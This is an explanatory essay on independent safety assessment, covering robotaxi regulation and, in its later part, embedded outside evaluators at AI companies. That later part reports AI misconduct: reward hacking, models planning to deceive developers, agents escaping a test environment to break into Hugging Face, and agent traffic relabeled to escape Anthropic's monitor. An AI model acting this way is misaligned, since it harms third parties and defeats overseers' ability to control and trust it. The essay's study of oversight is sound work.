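A compulsory yes can therefore make the assessor less honest and still stop more unsafe cars. Let a be the chance that an assessor objects to an unsafe car when the objection is only advice, and h the chance that managers follow that advice. Let v be the chance that the assessor objects when a yes is compulsory. The compulsory rule stops more unsafe cars if

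v > a × h.

Suppose an assessor who only gives advice objects to 90% of unsafe cars, but managers follow the advice a third of the time. Advice then stops 30% of unsafe cars. If a rule making objections binding puts so much pressure on the assessor that they object to only 60%, it still stops twice as many. But at a company where managers follow the advice 90% of the time, advice stops 81%, and the same rule would stop fewer. The rule could help most where managers ignore advice, but those managers may also put the most pressure on the assessor.

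A company can also shop for a lenient assessor. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe car, and the company can hire up to five, one after another, until one approves it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, even if all five are honest. A company that knows which assessors are lenient would need fewer attempts. Rules could require the company to disclose every assessor it has hired and what each one found, so that a regulator would see any rejections alongside the approval. Alternatively, the regulator could assign the assessor, which would prevent the shopping altogether.

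Columbia shows that a required approval offers little protection when the assessor depends on the people who want it. Requiring the headquarters safety office's signature on the readiness certificate did not keep the shuttle on the ground after the earlier foam strike. Koopman's rule works only with the other protections in his definition of independence, and it makes them more important.

### The case against a veto

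A veto may blur responsibility. Engineers who know that someone else has to approve the braking software may check it less carefully, and after an accident the company and the assessor can each blame the other. In a passage that Goodin quotes, the Columbia board says that NASA's head in the 1990s adopted a principle of the management theorist W. Edwards Deming. Under this principle, separate checks are unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive, because the people who do the work should bear the main responsibility for its quality. NASA was also reacting to a perception that the reforms after Challenger had created a "bloated and costly" safety programme.

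The board doubted that such principles could easily apply to a government agency. Even with an assessor, the company can keep the main responsibility for the car, as under a letter of no objection, while the assessor answers for the quality of the assessment. The company's engineers may still check less carefully than they would without an assessor, so the company should record which faults they missed.

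A more serious objection is that the assessor may be too cautious, because people may blame it for an accident but are unlikely to notice the lives that a delayed product would have saved. Suppose a safe robotaxi would prevent one death a month by replacing worse drivers, while an unsafe one would cause ten extra deaths before the company withdrew it. Another month of tests would show which it is. If p is the probability that the car is unsafe, launching now is better when 10p is less than 1 − p, or when p is below about 9%. An assessor who fears blame might refuse whenever p is above 2%, and between 2% and 9% that veto would lead to more deaths on average than launching.

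One remedy is to let a named executive overrule the assessor in writing, with the assessor's reasons attached. This limits the harm from an overcautious assessor, but it also gives power back to someone who may want to launch on schedule. The executive should therefore be outside the project and have no bonus that depends on the launch date.

Delay is the easiest objection to answer, since much of it comes from asking the assessor too late. A qualified acceptance can also shorten it. The assessor might let the robotaxi carry passengers in daylight on dry roads while the company collects the missing evidence for rain and darkness. Some delays are trivial compared with the harm they might prevent. For example, Ham worried that turning Columbia to photograph its wing would interrupt the crew's science experiments.

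How much power the assessor should have depends partly on whether the decision can be undone. A company can call its robotaxis back to the depot within hours if a fault appears, so letting an executive overrule the assessor may be reasonable for a small trial with a safety driver in each car. It is harder to justify for a decision like the space shuttle Columbia's re-entry, which nobody could reverse once it had begun.

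## Who checks the safety case of a self-driving vehicle

No US federal rule requires anyone outside a robotaxi company to check its safety case before its cars carry passengers. Under the US system of self-certification, makers declare that their new vehicles meet federal safety standards and then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and have unsafe vehicles recalled, but it doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale. In Europe and Japan, a maker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle.

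Self-certification works best when a standard specifies exactly what to measure. A maker that wants to launch on time may be tempted to exaggerate how quickly its car stops, but others can repeat the braking test and check. There is no such test for how well a car drives itself. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) explains that makers can generally add a self-driving system to a vehicle without the agency's approval if the vehicle meets existing standards, none of which covers the system's driving.

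In June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its brake standard to vehicles that have no brake pedal. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), their stopping distance would be measured from the moment the self-driving system sends the command to brake. A robotaxi that fails to detect a crawling child, and so never sends the command, could still meet the standard. The argument that it will detect the child belongs in the safety case.

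The regulator does get to ask questions about some vehicles before they launch. A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals doesn't meet standards written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, reports that NHTSA granted the first one for commercial robotaxis of this kind in 2026. But NHTSA is also rewriting the standards, and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. That would spare makers unnecessary paperwork about mirrors and wipers, but it would also give the regulator one less chance to ask questions before a launch.

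### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was looking at a phone.

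The board named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a reason it could happen. The self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no safety manager. It could check recordings of its test drivers but rarely did. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

At Thiokol and Boeing, engineers noticed a danger but failed to get their warning to the people who needed it. Uber had nobody whose main job was to look for such dangers. Authors tend to miss mistaken assumptions in their own work, and an independent reviewer might have caught one here by asking what the car would do about someone crossing in the middle of the block, though we can't be sure. Uber had also removed the second person from the car, who might have made up for the software's mistake.

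Outsiders had little chance to notice the problem either. In guidance issued in 2017, NHTSA had invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, but it neither required them nor evaluated those it received. Uber had published none before the crash. The board recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads and check whether the safeguards in each were adequate. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests.

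The second half of that recommendation matters more than the first, because a compulsory self-assessment that nobody evaluates would have made Uber describe its safety arrangements but left it as their only judge. NHTSA has not adopted the recommendation. It is preparing a successor to the 2017 guidance, which Fischer says will also be voluntary.

### The assessor in the AV STEP proposal

NHTSA came closest to requiring an independent assessment in January 2025, when it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which every applicant would have had to submit an assessment by an independent third party. Participating companies would have given the agency regular reports on their vehicles, and NHTSA would have published much of the information. Companies could also have used the programme to obtain exemptions for vehicles that needed them under the standards.

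NHTSA wanted the assessor to examine three subjects, beginning with industry standards. The assessor would have decided which standards were relevant and how far the vehicle conformed to each. If the company had departed from a standard, the assessor would have considered why, and how this might affect safety. NHTSA did not require any particular standard, because the standards for self-driving vehicles are still changing and some conflict with each other.

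The second subject was the safety case, including the company's safety management system. The assessor would have judged whether the evidence was sufficient to support the claims, not just whether each claim had some evidence. NHTSA listed nine matters to analyse, including whether the company had considered the full variety of possible crashes, including those in poor light or with people who use mobility aids. Another was whether its software tools were accurate, which would have covered the robotaxi company's simulator and its errors about wet roads.

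The assessor would also have looked at the company's leaders. NHTSA pointed out that if leaders put development milestones first, staff may not report safety concerns even when the written policy tells them to. The third subject was practical matters, such as staff training, dealings with local people and whether the vehicle could record the data the programme required.

NHTSA proposed two levels of participation, one for vehicles with a trained person ready to intervene and one for vehicles without. At the first level, the assessor could have accepted that person as the safeguard against a danger the software couldn't handle. The Tempe crash shows the risk in this, since Uber's test driver was supposed to be such a safeguard. But the assessor would also have had to judge how well the company made sure these people were effective, and Uber rarely checked its recordings, which would have been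 a bad sign.

#### Who could be an assessor

The assessor would have needed suitable education, experience, accreditations and resources. The company would have had to send NHTSA the CVs of the main people involved and the procedures they followed. This is better than just stating that the assessor is qualified, although a CV may not show whether someone can judge a pedestrian detector.

NHTSA divided conflicts of interest into those that would disqualify an assessment and those that the company only had to disclose.

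| The assessor's position | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Belongs to the company's own audit department | Disqualified |
| Owns a stake in the company, unless it is trivial or part of a diversified holding | Disqualified |
| Earns a fee that depends on the result | Disqualified |
| Took part in designing or making the vehicle | Disclosed |
| Helped to plan the project, for instance by recommending where to operate | Disclosed |
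| Hopes the company will hire it again | On neither list |

The first row is stricter than UL 4600 and ISO 26262, which both allow an employee to be the assessor. The fourth row is more lenient than UL 4600, which bars anyone who helped to develop the system. NHTSA thought a company might reduce the bias in such cases, so it preferred to judge each one separately. Its approach treats a financial stake as worse than having helped to develop the system. The experiments on people who advise one side and then try to be neutral suggest that having worked on the system can be a serious problem too.

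The last row shows the largest gap, because the company would still have chosen the assessor. NHTSA said that its lists might be incomplete and that it would consider any other sign of a conflict. But almost every commercial assessor hopes for repeat business, so the agency could hardly have treated that hope as a warning sign about a particular firm.

The proposal also addressed the problem less directly, by requiring the company to disclose any other assessment it had started on the same subjects, including any it had ended early. This would have let NHTSA see whether the company had been "forum shopping" for a lenient assessor. The agency would not have automatically rejected an assessment because of an earlier one, since a company may have a good reason to replace its assessor.

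The assessor's report would have listed every concern and recommendation, the materials reviewed, anything the company had refused to show, and the later changes to the vehicle that would make the conclusions out of date. The company would then have had to explain what it did about each recommendation, or why it did nothing. NHTSA could have spoken to the assessor without the company's permission, so the head of engineering could not have hidden a finding that, for example, the robotaxi might not stop for a crawling child.

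The assessor's job was to show how carefully the company had done its engineering, and to help NHTSA, a small agency, find the important parts of a very large file. A favourable assessment would not have guaranteed admission, and NHTSA said that admission would not guarantee that the vehicle was safe. It thought no available test could settle whether it was.

### What the carmakers objected to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, doubted that independent organisations could do the assessment. It asked what would make a third party acceptable and how much evidence would be enough. It also objected to the departure from self-certification, and asked NHTSA to let carmakers certify their own safety cases, as they do for compliance with the federal standards.

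The doubt about assessors is reasonable, since few outsiders have the necessary knowledge. The proposal also let the assessor choose the standards and didn't define how much evidence was enough, so two honest assessors might have reached different conclusions about the same robotaxi. A company could fairly complain that it didn't know what it had to do to pass.

The request to self-certify the safety case is harder to defend. When a maker certifies a stopping distance, someone else has set the limit and anyone can repeat the measurement. A maker that certified its own safety case would decide which hazards to consider, how much evidence was enough and whether it had provided that much. The alliance answered that an objective standard should come first, and it expected the programme to help produce one. NHTSA also hoped to develop standards later but said the necessary data, methods and metrics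 did not yet exist. Until they do, makers have no objective standard for driving to certify against.

The alliance also objected to the reporting requirements, warning that for most potential applicants the burden would probably outweigh the benefit of joining. Crowell & Moring quote a similar complaint from another industry group, the ACES Mobility Coalition. The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted the programme to be compulsory.

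These comments expose a weakness in any voluntary assessment. A company that is confident in its safety case may join to show the public that it has nothing to hide. Relatively clean plants in Gujarat seem to have chosen honest auditors for the same reason. But a company with doubts about its safety case can stay out and still put its vehicles on the road if they meet the existing standards. Making the programme less demanding might attract more companies, but the public would then learn less from their participation.

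NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. It had hoped to oversee a large share of self-driving operations but now expected "sparse participation". It also mentioned the concerns about the independent assessor, which it had considered an essential element. In its published summary, NHTSA cited progress in its other work on self-driving vehicles.

The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026. The strategy does not revive AV STEP or create binding duties. The department's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promises the first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive. According to Fischer, these standards are at an early stage, and NHTSA is still preparing a notice seeking public comment before it proposes a rule. In the meantime,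 defect investigations, recalls and crash reports continue. These can reveal a fault in a safety case, but often only after the vehicle has been on the road.

### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

A company can still hire an outside assessor voluntarily. In November 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, had audited two of its programmes over several months. Waymo said it was the first self-driving company to complete independent audits of both.

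In one audit, TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. It read the company's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and keeping the process running, then interviewed employees to check that they followed those policies. Its criteria were a best practice for safety case assessment from AVSC, an industry consortium, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of such cases. According to Waymo, the programme followed all the AVSC guidance and satisfied the ISO requirements.

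The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a Waymo car in a confusing situation requests information from a person at another location. Waymo says the car remains in control and doesn't rely solely on the answer. TÜV SÜD examined the staff's training and how they do the work, and spent several days watching them. It compared the programme with another AVSC best practice and again found that Waymo followed it.

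The interviews and the site visit make these audits more useful than a review of documents alone. At Uber, a similar visit might have revealed that managers rarely looked at the recordings of their test drivers. But both audits examined processes, and an auditor can confirm that Waymo has a rule for deciding whether evidence is sufficient, and that its staff follow it, without judging whether the evidence about pedestrians at dusk is sufficient. Waymo claimed more than this when it said that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence".

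A good process should still make a safe vehicle more likely. Suppose a robotaxi has an 80% chance of being safe enough, and 95% of companies with safe robotaxis would pass a process audit, but so would 60% of companies with unsafe ones. A pass then raises the chance to about 86% (0.76 divided by 0.88), compared with about 98% in the earlier example of a strict assessor who judged the braking system itself. The figures are invented, but a process audit will generally be weaker evidence as long as careful companies can build unsafe cars.

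Waymo's announcement gives TÜV SÜD's conclusions in a few sentences and does not include an audit report, so readers can't see whether the auditors had any concerns, what they asked for and didn't get, or which future changes would require a new audit. Under AV STEP, NHTSA would have received all of this. Waymo does not say who paid, but it calls the audit a fundamental part of its safety strategy, which suggests that it commissioned the work. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's programme for dealing with emergency services, so Waymo was a repeat client. Nothing suggests that this changed the result, but readers could judge this better if they saw the report.

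The audits might have saved Waymo some work under AV STEP. NHTSA would have let an assessor rely on an earlier review of a particular standard after verifying the review's methods and results and whether it still applied. The assessor would still have had to judge the evidence in the safety case.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, two days before NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, in two versions with much the same content. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country puts into effect through its own laws, so it can also suit countries that use self-certification.

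UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that makers must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the self-driving system. They must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Their test tools, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. After launch, they must monitor and report on the vehicles' performance.

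The proposed Global Technical Regulation required the maker to document a safety case supported by simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At a meeting in March, whose minutes GlobalAutoRegs also reproduces, Japan's representative explained that the two drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach lets the rules cover dangers that no standard test includes, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the judgment of whoever reads the safety case.

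#### The audits and the authority

The draft from early 2026 called for periodic independent audits of the safety management system, both internal and external, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Employees and outside firms face different pressures, so each kind of audit can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. But both examine the management system, so, as with TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo, a company could pass and still have a weak safety argument about pedestrians.

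Under the UN Regulation, an approval authority has to be satisfied before the vehicle goes on sale. The authority does not own shares in the company and doesn't lose a client if it refuses. US federal law does not require this outside judgment, and AV STEP is voluntary. Makers who decide that the burden outweighs the benefit can avoid the UN requirement only by not selling the vehicle in countries that apply the regulation.

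Countries that apply UN Regulations generally accept one another's approvals, so a maker can get approval in one country and sell in others. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it, according to the minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that receive approvals therefore don't have to hire their own experts in machine learning. But if one authority is easier to satisfy than the others, makers have a reason to apply there, and passengers in the other countries then depend on its judgment.

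Consistent guidance could reduce the differences between authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that explains what evidence makers should provide and aims to have authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments in October 2026 to harmonise the audit provisions and to require an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

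#### The same rules under self-certification

The United States supported the UN rules, and Fischer reports that its September strategy aims to win recognition abroad for American self-certification. If NHTSA adopted the Global Technical Regulation without adding an outside assessor, a maker could write the safety case, conclude that the risk was not unreasonable and certify its own conclusion. An approval authority in another country might read the same document and reject it. Other countries may therefore accept American self-certification more readily for stopping distances than for safety cases.

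NHTSA's planned competency standards would suit self-certification better. NHTSA says they are meant to meet the strict requirement in American law that vehicle standards be objective. A test in which a dummy crawls across a track at dusk would give much the same result whoever ran it, so the maker's stake in the result would matter less. But such a test covers only dangers that its writers have thought of. In 2018, a standard written by people who shared Uber's assumptions might not have included a test for a woman pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block.

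## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable AI models also judge the safety of those models. They test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then write a report on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As with the safety of a robotaxi's driving, there is no agreed way to measure this, so the conclusion depends heavily on the company's judgment.

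Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote such a report in February 2026. One section argued, partly from a survey of how people inside the company used the model, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was the outside reviewer and had access to some unpublished material. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

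METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It thought Anthropic's argument for the same conclusion was inadequate. Authors can easily miss this kind of weakness, because people who are confident of an answer have little reason to look for flaws in the argument for it.

### What tests of a finished model leave out

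Outsiders have tested AI models for years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, laboratory planning and skill at cyberattacks, among other things. The testers usually send tasks to a nearly finished model through an online interface and study what it does, without visiting the company.

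In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests give limited insight into risks that depend on how a company trains, uses and supervises its models. Part of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Halfway through training, a model may also openly plan to deceive its developers and later stop showing such plans, so someone who sees only the final version would find no sign of them. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%.

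Tests before release also miss what models do inside the company. Developers use their most capable models to write code and run experiments as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during internal testing, before the public could use the agents.

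The company's safeguards are just as hard to judge from outside. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic used to monitor its agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabeled an agent's traffic, which then went entirely unmonitored. METR said some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

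Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions it sees, but sees only 60% of what the agents do. It then catches 57% of all harmful actions (0.60 × 0.95). An outsider who tests the monitor on sample records would report 95%, and would need access to the company's systems to find out that the monitor doesn't see the other 40% of the activity.

### From pledges to agreements

Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

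In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" too. An embedded evaluator is an assessor with that kind of access to a company's systems, staff and records. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to work with external auditors or evaluators.

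Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people received company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but also decides what falls into them. Its other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

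A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is assessing OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

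The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on accounts by both the evaluators and the companies, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would detect it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
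| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many past records |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | A public report, without results on internal-only models |
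| Redaction | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. If a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, a delay gives the company time to fix it. But a long delay could make the report much less useful, because AI companies release new models every few months.

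#### How far OpenAI's access falls short

Transluce states that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. One of its managers said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

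By early December, Apollo Research had also complained publicly that OpenAI had given it access too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

Narrow access weakens a reassuring report more than an alarming one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has learned to subvert its developers' control, and that the evidence would lie in one of ten parts of its training, each equally likely. An evaluator who examines one part and finds nothing should lower the estimate only to about 18% (0.18 divided by 0.98). One who examines nine parts and finds nothing should lower it to about 2%. Real evaluators would also overlook some evidence in the parts they examined. But a single clear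 example of subversion would be important even if the evaluator had seen only one part.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be careful. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people who work on site will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They suggest measures such as vetting staff, limiting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

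### What redaction did to METR's report on Anthropic

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A company whose models do much of the work of building their successors may develop dangerous abilities faster than anyone can check them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

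METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This disclosure is much better than a report that looks complete but isn't, though readers who wanted to check METR's reasoning still had to take much of it on trust.

Anthropic's August report shows what outside evaluators can add when they read the private version. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and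 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this only because an outsider had seen the private figures and could publish a different reading of them.

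Deeper access may make it harder to publish the evidence. In a pilot in February and March, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. By November, METR had seen more of Anthropic's confidential information but could show readers less of the evidence that had persuaded it. This is only one comparison, and METR addressed different questions in the two reports.

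Outsiders also can't easily judge whether a redaction is justified. Details that help a rival train models faster may be dangerous to publish and are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic can have both safety and business reasons to redact them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Someone outside the company could read the full report and decide disputed redactions.

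### The conditions that evaluators want

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies developing the most capable models. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The letter sets five conditions:

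- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company uses more than one evaluating organisation, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
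- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and the funding continues after such findings.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, and can talk to staff one to one.

The forum's AEF-1 standard also defines terms of this kind, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Some of the signatories work for Transluce, METR or SecureBio, which would gain access and influence if companies accepted the letter's conditions. This doesn't make the conditions wrong, and most of them resemble rules that older industries adopted after their own failures.

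Charnock and colleagues make more detailed proposals. They want embedded evaluators to examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are able and allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give the evaluator a specific reason. Two of the paper's eight authors also signed the forum's letter, so it is not surprising that the paper and the letter broadly agree.

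The paper also proposes that a named senior employee answer for the company's response and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if other routes failed, to a government body. Under current arrangements, evaluators can publish a warning, but a company that ignores it may never have to explain why.

### Testing the arrangements for independence

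#### Authorship and advice

None of the evaluators built the models they assess, so they avoid the most obvious way of losing independence. But giving advice could still make them partly responsible for the models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make models safer, but if Goodfire later had to judge whether the same training was safe, it would be assessing results it had helped produce.

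METR could face a milder version of this problem. It recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options for Anthropic's surveys. If Anthropic follows the advice, METR will later review a survey it helped improve. METR can reduce the problem by assigning the next review to staff who didn't work on the recommendations.

An evaluator that uses AI agents to read thousands of records should also consider who made the agents. Agents that run on the model under assessment, or on a closely related one, may share its blind spots or favour its output.

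#### Pressure through access

An AI company can't dismiss an evaluator's employees, but it can make their work harder. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. Transluce will publish its requests, which of them OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so an unreasonable refusal would at least cause OpenAI some embarrassment.

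In the model of the decision to sign, an evaluator who takes no fee can still lose access by giving a bad verdict. Without access it can't write the next report, and its staff may sincerely believe that a cautious report this year is better for safety than no report next year. The forum's letter deals with retaliation by lawsuit and loss of funding. A promise of access for a fixed period, which the company could end early only for reasons set out in advance, would protect evaluators from a less visible form of retaliation, the withdrawal of access.

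The rules on talking to employees may matter even more. Apollo can speak freely only with OpenAI staff whom the company has approved. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. But an employee with a serious worry may not want the company to know about the conversation. Some of Boeing's delegated engineers and some members of NASA's damage team were afraid to speak up.

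Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This guards against rumours and honest mistakes. It also means that Apollo could be unable to pass on a warning from an engineer like Roger Boisjoly, who couldn't prove that the cold would make Challenger's seals fail. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know something was missing.

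#### Money and friendship

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

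Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture helps other businesses use AI and relies heavily on a tool Anthropic makes, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. But it has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic's fees. Still, the arrangement seems to break the forum's condition against other significant business. The signatories published that condition on the day Anthropic announced the partnership.

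Anthropic accepts that paying the evaluator directly is not ideal and would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. In Gujarat, auditors reported more accurately under a system that combined central payment, random assignment and repeat measurements. Paying into a pool would remove only part of the problem if Anthropic still picked Accenture. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

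Evaluators can also have personal ties to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and unequivocally answers no. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw.

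The comparison with accountants is fair, because social ties can bias people who take no money and intend to be honest. METR's published work is some evidence against such bias. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, and that a warning threshold might have been passed without acknowledgement in the summer. Yet in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This could mean that the risk really was low, or that friendly evaluators find it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion. A second evaluator without such ties could help distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason for the forum's condition on several viewpoints.

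#### Who knows enough

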